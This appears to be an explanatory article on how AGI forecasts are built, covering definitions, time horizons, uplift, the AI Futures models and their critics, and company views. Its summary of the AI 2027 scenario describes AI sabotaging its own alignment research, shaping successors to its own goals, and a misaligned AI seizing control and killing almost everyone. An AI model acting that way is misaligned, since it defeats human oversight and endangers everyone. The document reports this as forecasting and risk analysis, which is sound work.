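# How experts and organisations forecast the path to AGI, and who they expect to drive it

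## What a forecast of the path to AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Researchers, AI companies and research institutes publish forecasts of when it will arrive. Many also describe which advances will bring it about, what those advances will need, who will make them and what will follow. A trajectory forecast describes these steps, causes and actors rather than giving only a date.

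Two forecasts from autumn 2026 give similar dates. In October Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In November the AI Futures Project, a research group that builds forecasting models and scenarios, published a revised forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

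Forecasters differ more on the path to AGI than on the date. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to get there by taking over AI research. For them the decisive point is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After that, they expect AI to build better AI. Hassabis focuses on the technical problems that remain. Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to solve, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), quotes him as seeing hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. A forecast date alone therefore doesn't show which signs of progress to watch. Under Lifland's forecast, the sign is how much of the research AI does inside the companies, while under Hassabis's it is whether the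 known gaps close.

### The parts of a forecast

A full forecast of the path to AGI has six parts. The target is the event the forecaster dates. The mechanism is the process that produces it, such as larger training runs, a new learning method or AI doing AI research. The mechanism's inputs are data, algorithms, research labour, money and compute, which is the computing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users. The actors are the people and organisations that do the work, above all the frontier developers, which are the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time. The last two parts are the order of the steps and their speed. Forecasters care most about the speed of takeoff, the period from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI.

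| Part | Lifland and colleagues | Hassabis, as 澎湃新闻 and 24matins report |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A superhuman AI researcher, then AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |
| Mechanism | AI automates AI research | Google DeepMind solves the remaining technical limits |
| Key input | Research labour, which AI increasingly supplies | Compute, which he called the biggest bottleneck in April 2026 |
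| Actors | The leading US companies, with China as a possible thief of their methods | Google DeepMind, then scientists working with AGI |
| Order | AI research first, other white-collar work after it | AGI first, then the sciences |
| Speed | Possibly both milestones within 2027 | A century of change in ten years |

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's founding charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, a system that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They add that it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most".

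Such a loose definition lets a company announce that a model it sells has reached AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term once carried legal weight because AGI was a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. That is no longer the case, which leaves OpenAI free to make such announcements.

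Surveys usually ask about high-level machine intelligence instead, a term with two quite different definitions. An older one requires AI to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace's 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers requires AI to do every task better or more cheaply than people, as 80,000 Hours explains in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That survey is also the clearest example of how much wording affects forecasts. Its median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify on technical grounds. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may expect people to keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines can do, or that they did not think the questions through.

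The later of the two targets in the AI Futures Project's forecast is top-expert-dominating AI, which must match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than the older survey wording because the comparison is with the best experts rather than typical workers. Sarma and colleagues include adapting to new situations and learning new skills among those tasks.

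Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. One axis is performance, in six levels from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforms all humans). A Level 4 system, called Virtuoso, performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The other axis is generality. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo were Virtuoso but narrow, and the grid listed no general system at that level. On this scheme, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is incomplete unless it names a level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

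*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that definition. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests, to divide cognition into ten domains, and gives AI systems versions of the tests that psychologists give people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory.

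A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% around the start of 2029. Whether the line means anything depends on how one combines the domains. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its average is 81%, although a person with no long-term memory could hardly hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and varies an exponent *p* in the way the scores combine. In a generalised mean of *n* scores,

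M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest domains. As *p* approaches zero, the score in the example falls from 81% to 0%. A forecaster who uses the average can extrapolate a trend, but with a low *p* the predicted date depends on when somebody fixes memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the cognitive definition also leaves open whether good answers to prompts are enough or a system must act on its own. 80,000 Hours criticises the four-part definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

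Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who agree on what AGI is may still be predicting when different events will happen. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists when any system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed when people can use it in widespread products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

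A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. A company could have the system running in 2030, and other firms could then spend years on approvals, integration and the redesign of jobs before employment statistics showed any change. Fifteen years would be quick compared with electricity, which American factories began adopting two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory, so the ChatGPT figure is evidence about the second stage and little evidence about the third.

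The wording of many targets places them in one stage. The superhuman AI researcher is a first-stage target because it only needs to exist inside one company. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, chose a second-stage target. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be commercially available, to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Those conditions explain part of the difference between the experts' median year, 2050, and Hassabis's date. "Transformative AI", a term for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a third-stage target.

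*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including when humans drop out of AI research and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Both might happen before AI had much effect on the wider economy.

### Time horizon, uplift and effective compute

To get from today's systems to a target, forecasters need something to extrapolate.

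A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the standard estimates for software tasks. It estimated a horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% for an early version of the later model Mythos. These figures are not comparable, because a model's horizon is longer when the required success rate is lower.

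The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's set. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's set. Nobody knows what horizon would count as success. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to their "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

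They prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track (uplift − 1) and assume it grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in late spring 2028.

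The starting value is the forecast's weakest input. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the other two numbers stay the same, a starting value of 4 brings the automated coder's predicted arrival forward to about September 2027, and a value of 1.2 delays it to about May 2029.

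Uplift in one kind of work also speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues warn that speeding up all AI progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Research also needs compute for experiments, and the supply of compute doesn't grow when staff work faster.

Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale. It is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that yield more capability from the same compute. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computing power, effective compute triples even if the hardware stays the same. But judging two systems to be equal requires first choosing a measure of capability. The August update acknowledges this difficulty and also calls the idea that one number for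 training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

### The likeliest year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later decades. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the total chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030. AGI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time.

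The difference between a mode and a median has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario of rapid AI progress *AI 2027* after their modal year at the time. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030. Several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians or model outputs, which exaggerated the change.

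A forecast can also mislead readers who overlook its conditions. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove its dates wrong. The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to somewhere in the later 2050s, by rough interpolation.

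### Who makes the forecasts, and in what form

Company leaders make their forecasts in interviews, essays and submissions to governments. 80,000 Hours credits them with the best view of the next generation of systems but notes that they have reason to promote their own work. They tend to be specific about how AGI will arrive but vague about what would count as reaching it. For example, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but the prediction wasn't precise enough to be proved false until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated it.

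Surveys and forecasting platforms give probabilities for a written milestone, but usually don't describe how it would be reached. Quantitative models, such as those of the AI Futures Project, use explicit assumptions to estimate how inputs affect the speed of progress, so readers can change an assumption and see how the forecast date changes.

A scenario, a concrete story of one possible future, can cover all six parts, but only by including many details that its authors think unlikely. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in episode *50* (2026), that the *AI 2027* team chose what it thought most likely on the main questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in the rest. For example, the team forced itself to name specific goals for the story's AI, knowing that any particular guess would probably be wrong.

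## The view that AI will soon automate AI research

The forecasters with the shortest timelines mostly rely on one mechanism, in which AI companies use AI to do research that yields better AI, and the better AI does the next round of research faster. If each round brings a large enough gain, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

AI research is a plausible place for such a loop to start. Much of it is programming, and a computer can check a program by running it, so a company can train a model on huge numbers of coding problems without paying people to mark the answers. *AI 2027* adds that AI companies can also train on their own large codebases. They have a strong motive, because the company that automates most of its research will pull ahead of its rivals. The loop also depends little on the outside world. An AI company can use a new model for research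 months before selling it, whereas a hospital has to change its procedures before AI can do much of its work.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little over threefold, and algorithmic progress had added about as much again. The third source of progress was making better use of the models, which he called "unhobbling". A model that can reason before it answers, use tools and work on a task for days is far more useful than the same model used only as a chatbot.

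Together, the first two trends multiply effective compute by about 10 each year, or 10,000 over four years. Aschenbrenner's own estimate for the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027, was a multiple of between 1,000 and a million, with a best guess of 100,000. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about that large, and he compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. Most of this argument extrapolates measured trends, but its last step depends on how much effective compute it takes to replace a researcher, which nobody had measured.

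His next step, from AGI to an intelligence explosion, relied on running many copies of an automated researcher. A company that has trained one can run it on all its chips at once, and Aschenbrenner thought this could amount to 100 million human researchers working day and night. They might then make a decade's algorithmic progress in a year or less. He accepted that progress would be slowed by the supply of chips for experiments, which wouldn't grow with the number of copies, but he expected automated researchers to get much more out of each experiment, for example by making fewer mistakes and testing more ideas at small scale. How much more they would get is still the main uncertainty in forecasts of this kind.

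### The path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells the same kind of story month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw out several complete drafts. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

The leading US company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. In 2025 it sells agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but some coding agents already save their users hours or days. Meanwhile, OpenBrain spends $100 billion on data centres and focuses its next models on AI research.

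| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | What produces it | Speed of algorithmic progress (humans alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | More compute, and training aimed at AI research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | AI-generated data, recordings of people at work, and almost continuous training on hard tasks | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | Two new methods, found with the help of thousands of Agent-2 copies | 4 |
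| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | About 10 in mid-2027, before Agent-4 exists |

The figure of 10 comes from a summary of the scenario, *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*.

Agent-1 has more factual knowledge than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it fails at long tasks unless someone divides them up. Junior software engineers struggle to find work in 2026, while people who can manage teams of AIs do well. Agent-2 never finishes training, because OpenBrain updates it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing (its "research taste") only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain.

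Agent-3 is built with two new methods that address limits of its predecessors. One lets the model reason in a richer internal format than text, and the other lets it learn more efficiently from solutions that took a lot of computation to find. OpenBrain can then run 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

AI 2027 estimates that this workforce makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is one part of research and each extra coder adds less than the last. It also attributes about half of past AI progress to more compute, so the overall pace only roughly doubles. The scenario therefore assumes severe bottlenecks, though critics sometimes attack it as if it assumed that a million times more labour meant a million times more progress. It still reaches an explosion because OpenBrain uses its automated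 coders to build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks. In one exercise, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and a set of research problems, and earn higher scores for more impressive results. The scenario needs this training to work within months, although research taste is harder to train than coding because results take longer to come in and there is less data.

### What China and the US government do

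China's leading company in the story, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Export controls on chips have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its leadership responds by bringing the country's AI companies into one national effort and sending most new chips to a giant site at a nuclear power plant. More chips alone can't close the gap, because OpenBrain's better models also speed up its research. So in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and DeepCent uses the stolen model in its own research.

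The US government mostly reacts to events. OpenBrain briefs officials early because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company, and because a friendly White House can help with security and red tape. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain but follows advisers who warn against it. After the theft, he sends military and intelligence staff to guard the company and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections. The theft saves DeepCent months of work, but its larger effect is to give both governments a reason to fear any delay.

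OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. It cites safety, but it also wants to use the models for research and hide their capabilities from competitors. The public therefore learns about each advance late.

### The two endings

In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence by late 2027, becoming much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their AI is sabotaging research into its own alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions. When the company decides to carry on, an employee resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Lifland recounts on AXRP that a committee of government officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

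In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs its successors to share its own goals rather than its makers', and it spreads through the company and the government because it is so useful. In 2028 industry grows explosively as robots build more robots, since neither the United States nor China dares to hold back while the other expands. The two countries agree on a treaty and have their AIs build a joint successor to enforce it. Both AIs are misaligned, and the successor serves their goals instead of enforcing the treaty. It waits until it can survive without people, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

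In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The company switches to a safer way of building AI and again reaches superintelligence. There is another treaty with China, but this time the American AI is aligned.

The AI 2027 team thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown ending. They added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might involve and partly so that readers wouldn't think them more certain than they were. Lifland says the team also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. Even in the published slowdown ending, OpenBrain never has time to make sure that its fixes work, and is lucky that they do.

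The scenario's assumption that a single company dominates is one of its more doubtful ones. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, and the AI Futures Project wrote a variant in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. The mechanism doesn't depend on this assumption, because several companies could automate their research at the same time, although a vote by one committee would then no longer be enough to slow them all.

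### The first timeline model and its critics

The scenario came with a quantitative model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes in early 2025. It gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubled every four and a half months, and superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model then moved the arrival date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

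In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the code and the write-up. Its main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 90% as long, the time needed for *n* doublings is

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As *n* grows, this approaches 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or what the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder requires. Another reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

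The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of large disagreements about the target. One of the model's two main forecasters set the required horizon at six weeks of work, and Lifland set it at ten years. Before any speed-up from AI research, exponential growth takes about 45 months to reach the lower target and 73 months to reach the higher one. The superexponential curve takes about 29 and 37 months, which shrinks the gap from about 28 months to about eight.

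The data could not settle which curve was right. METR had only 11 points at the time. The physicist fitted two different three-parameter curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. There were more specific faults too:

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of AI. One of the forecasters had put the figure at between 3% and 30%.
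- A second version of the model included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The simulation never used the curve, and the forecasters entered their own dates instead.
- A graph that the team had shared as its prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth and paid the critic a $500 bounty. He still thought some form of superexponential growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He also defended using judgement where data are missing, because leaving out an important factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

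Lifland's main reply was that the conclusion still held. An updated version of the model moved the medians to 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Even with no superexponential growth, the chance stayed above 10%. These results support the claim that the scenario was a serious possibility, but they don't justify treating the model as independent evidence for the date, because so much of the result came from the forecasters' own estimates. Lifland acknowledged that he had probably fitted some of them to his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to. He had also distrusted the model himself, and his own median was 2030 when the model's was December 2028.

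### How the AI Futures Model works

The team replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers AI research from the automation of coding to superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, 2025).

The forecast first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when the leading company will have that much. Before then, partial automation already speeds up research a little. But an automated coder still needs someone to choose the experiments and enough chips to run them. The second stage therefore automates research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. A lab whose AI chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips, which partly makes up for the shortage of compute. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher.

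In the third stage, progress speeds up if AI improves faster than research gets harder. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, because people find the easy ideas first. If the better AI from each doubling also makes research twice as productive, the next doubling takes only 1.5 ÷ 2, or three-quarters, as long. A first doubling of 12 months leads to one of 9 months, then 6.75 months, and the whole series would finish within 48 months if nothing else intervened. But if each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as productive, the next one takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows unless more compute becomes available.

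The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows, which is very hard to measure. In August 2026 Kokotajlo set this rate at 3 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.3. Lifland had just raised his figure because of unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

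With Lifland's settings from December, improving taste was enough to sustain an explosion in only 38% of the model's runs. The median run took five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Lifland's is shorter than the model's mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Both men still expected a slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*, which lasts less than a year. In August the team added to the model the time it takes to retrain an AI system with newly discovered methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

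### Three ways to date the automated coder

The first stage needs an estimate of how far today's AI is from an automated coder. The team originally based this on time horizons. In early 2026 Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year of work. Reaching that from a horizon of three hours takes a little over nine doublings, or about 37 months at his estimate of four months each. His median at the time was a little over two years away, so the forecast depended on the doublings getting faster. By August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed disagreement over this acceleration among the method's "huge weaknesses", a criticism close to the physicist's original complaint.

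The second method, which the team now prefers, uses coding uplift. Take some illustrative numbers. Uplift is 1.5 today, an automated coder requires 5, and (uplift − 1) doubles every six months. The quantity to extrapolate is then 0.5, and it has to reach 4. It goes from 0.5 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, which is three doublings, or 18 months. In general the number of doublings is

log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)].

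Errors in the target affect a forecast based on uplift less than one based on time horizons. If an automated coder required an uplift of 9 rather than 5, it would arrive only six months later. In the full model, each doubling takes less time as automation spreads, which makes the predicted date earlier.

The third method extrapolates revenue. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on it. Scores currently rise by about 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows about tenfold a year. If a forecaster thought that a company with an automated coder would earn 30 times as much as the leader does today (again an invented figure), revenue would reach that level in about 18 months on this trend. The team expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold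 a year, and at sixfold it would take 23 months. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and nobody knows how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date in August, although he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. This agreement mildly supports his forecast, but he chose all the inputs, and the team acknowledged that wanting to confirm its existing views might have influenced those choices.

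### How the forecasts have moved

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because its developers now expected AI to help less before that point. Their timelines then got shorter again during 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Smaller gains from partly automated research |
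| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its test, and the new version showed a faster trend. New models from three companies had kept up with that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. This change was a judgement about what the job requires rather than a new measurement.

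Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had compared events with their team's scenario and estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast, which implied an automated coder in 2028.

There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In August Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. He got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model, but lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. He worried, among other things, that AI might become technically able to do the work before anyone could trust it to, which would slow the growth of uplift.

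### The November 2026 forecast

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. By their estimate, AI's contribution was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after lagging behind it for more than a year.

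METR's estimate was the biggest reason the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. They get late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, and mid-2028 from its employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. They also looked at only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7 estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May moved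 the date later.

These results agree more closely than the evidence behind them justifies. Most of the methods use figures about a single company, and several use the same METR estimate or the same employee reports, so a mistake in one source would affect many of the dates. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The selected model runs are also questionable because they come from a model that had just missed a large change. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

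On the other hand, several of the simple extrapolations assume that AI will not speed up research any further. If the feedback loop is real, the dates they give are too late. The case for 2027 therefore depends on the recent pace being roughly what METR estimates and lasting about another year, not on an intelligence explosion having already started. Lifland and colleagues think this likely enough to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which their later scenario *AI 2040* describes.

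Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who is sceptical of a sudden explosion, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

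## What the AI companies say about the path

If AI automates AI research, it will do so first inside a few companies, whose leaders have published their own accounts of the path. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect AI that does AI research to determine how fast AI advances, and both have given dates for it. Google DeepMind also takes this prospect seriously but thinks some ideas are still missing. Meta and Microsoft have written more about what superintelligence should be for than about how to build it.

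### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expected slow experiments, missing data, laws and institutions to limit the pace of change even with this much intelligence, so he forecast that biology would make 50 to 100 years' progress in five to ten years.

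The forecast became firmer with each document. In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had made no such claim. Anthropic also told the White House, without qualification, that companies would build powerful AI during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

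Amodei explained the mechanism in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mainly about risks. He argued that public opinion swings between saying AI has hit a wall and getting excited about a breakthrough, while AI's cognitive abilities improve smoothly. He also described a feedback loop that "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where AI builds its successor on its own (quoted in Lockwood). That range runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028, so only its early end fits the date in the blog post. Amodei wanted democracies to reach that point first. He wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

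*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, says the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Scientific American reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025. Neither figure measures the speed of research. In autumn 2025 AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, but Redwood Research pointed out that employees thought it made them only 20–40% faster.

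The June report also described three possible futures, listed in the anonymous summary *Anthropic recursive self improvement*. Progress might level off while today's abilities spread through the economy. AI might keep making research more efficient while people still set its direction, which Anthropic thought most likely. Or AI might reach full recursive self-improvement, building its own successors at a pace limited by compute. The company wrote of this last possibility, "We are not there yet," and added that it was not inevitable.

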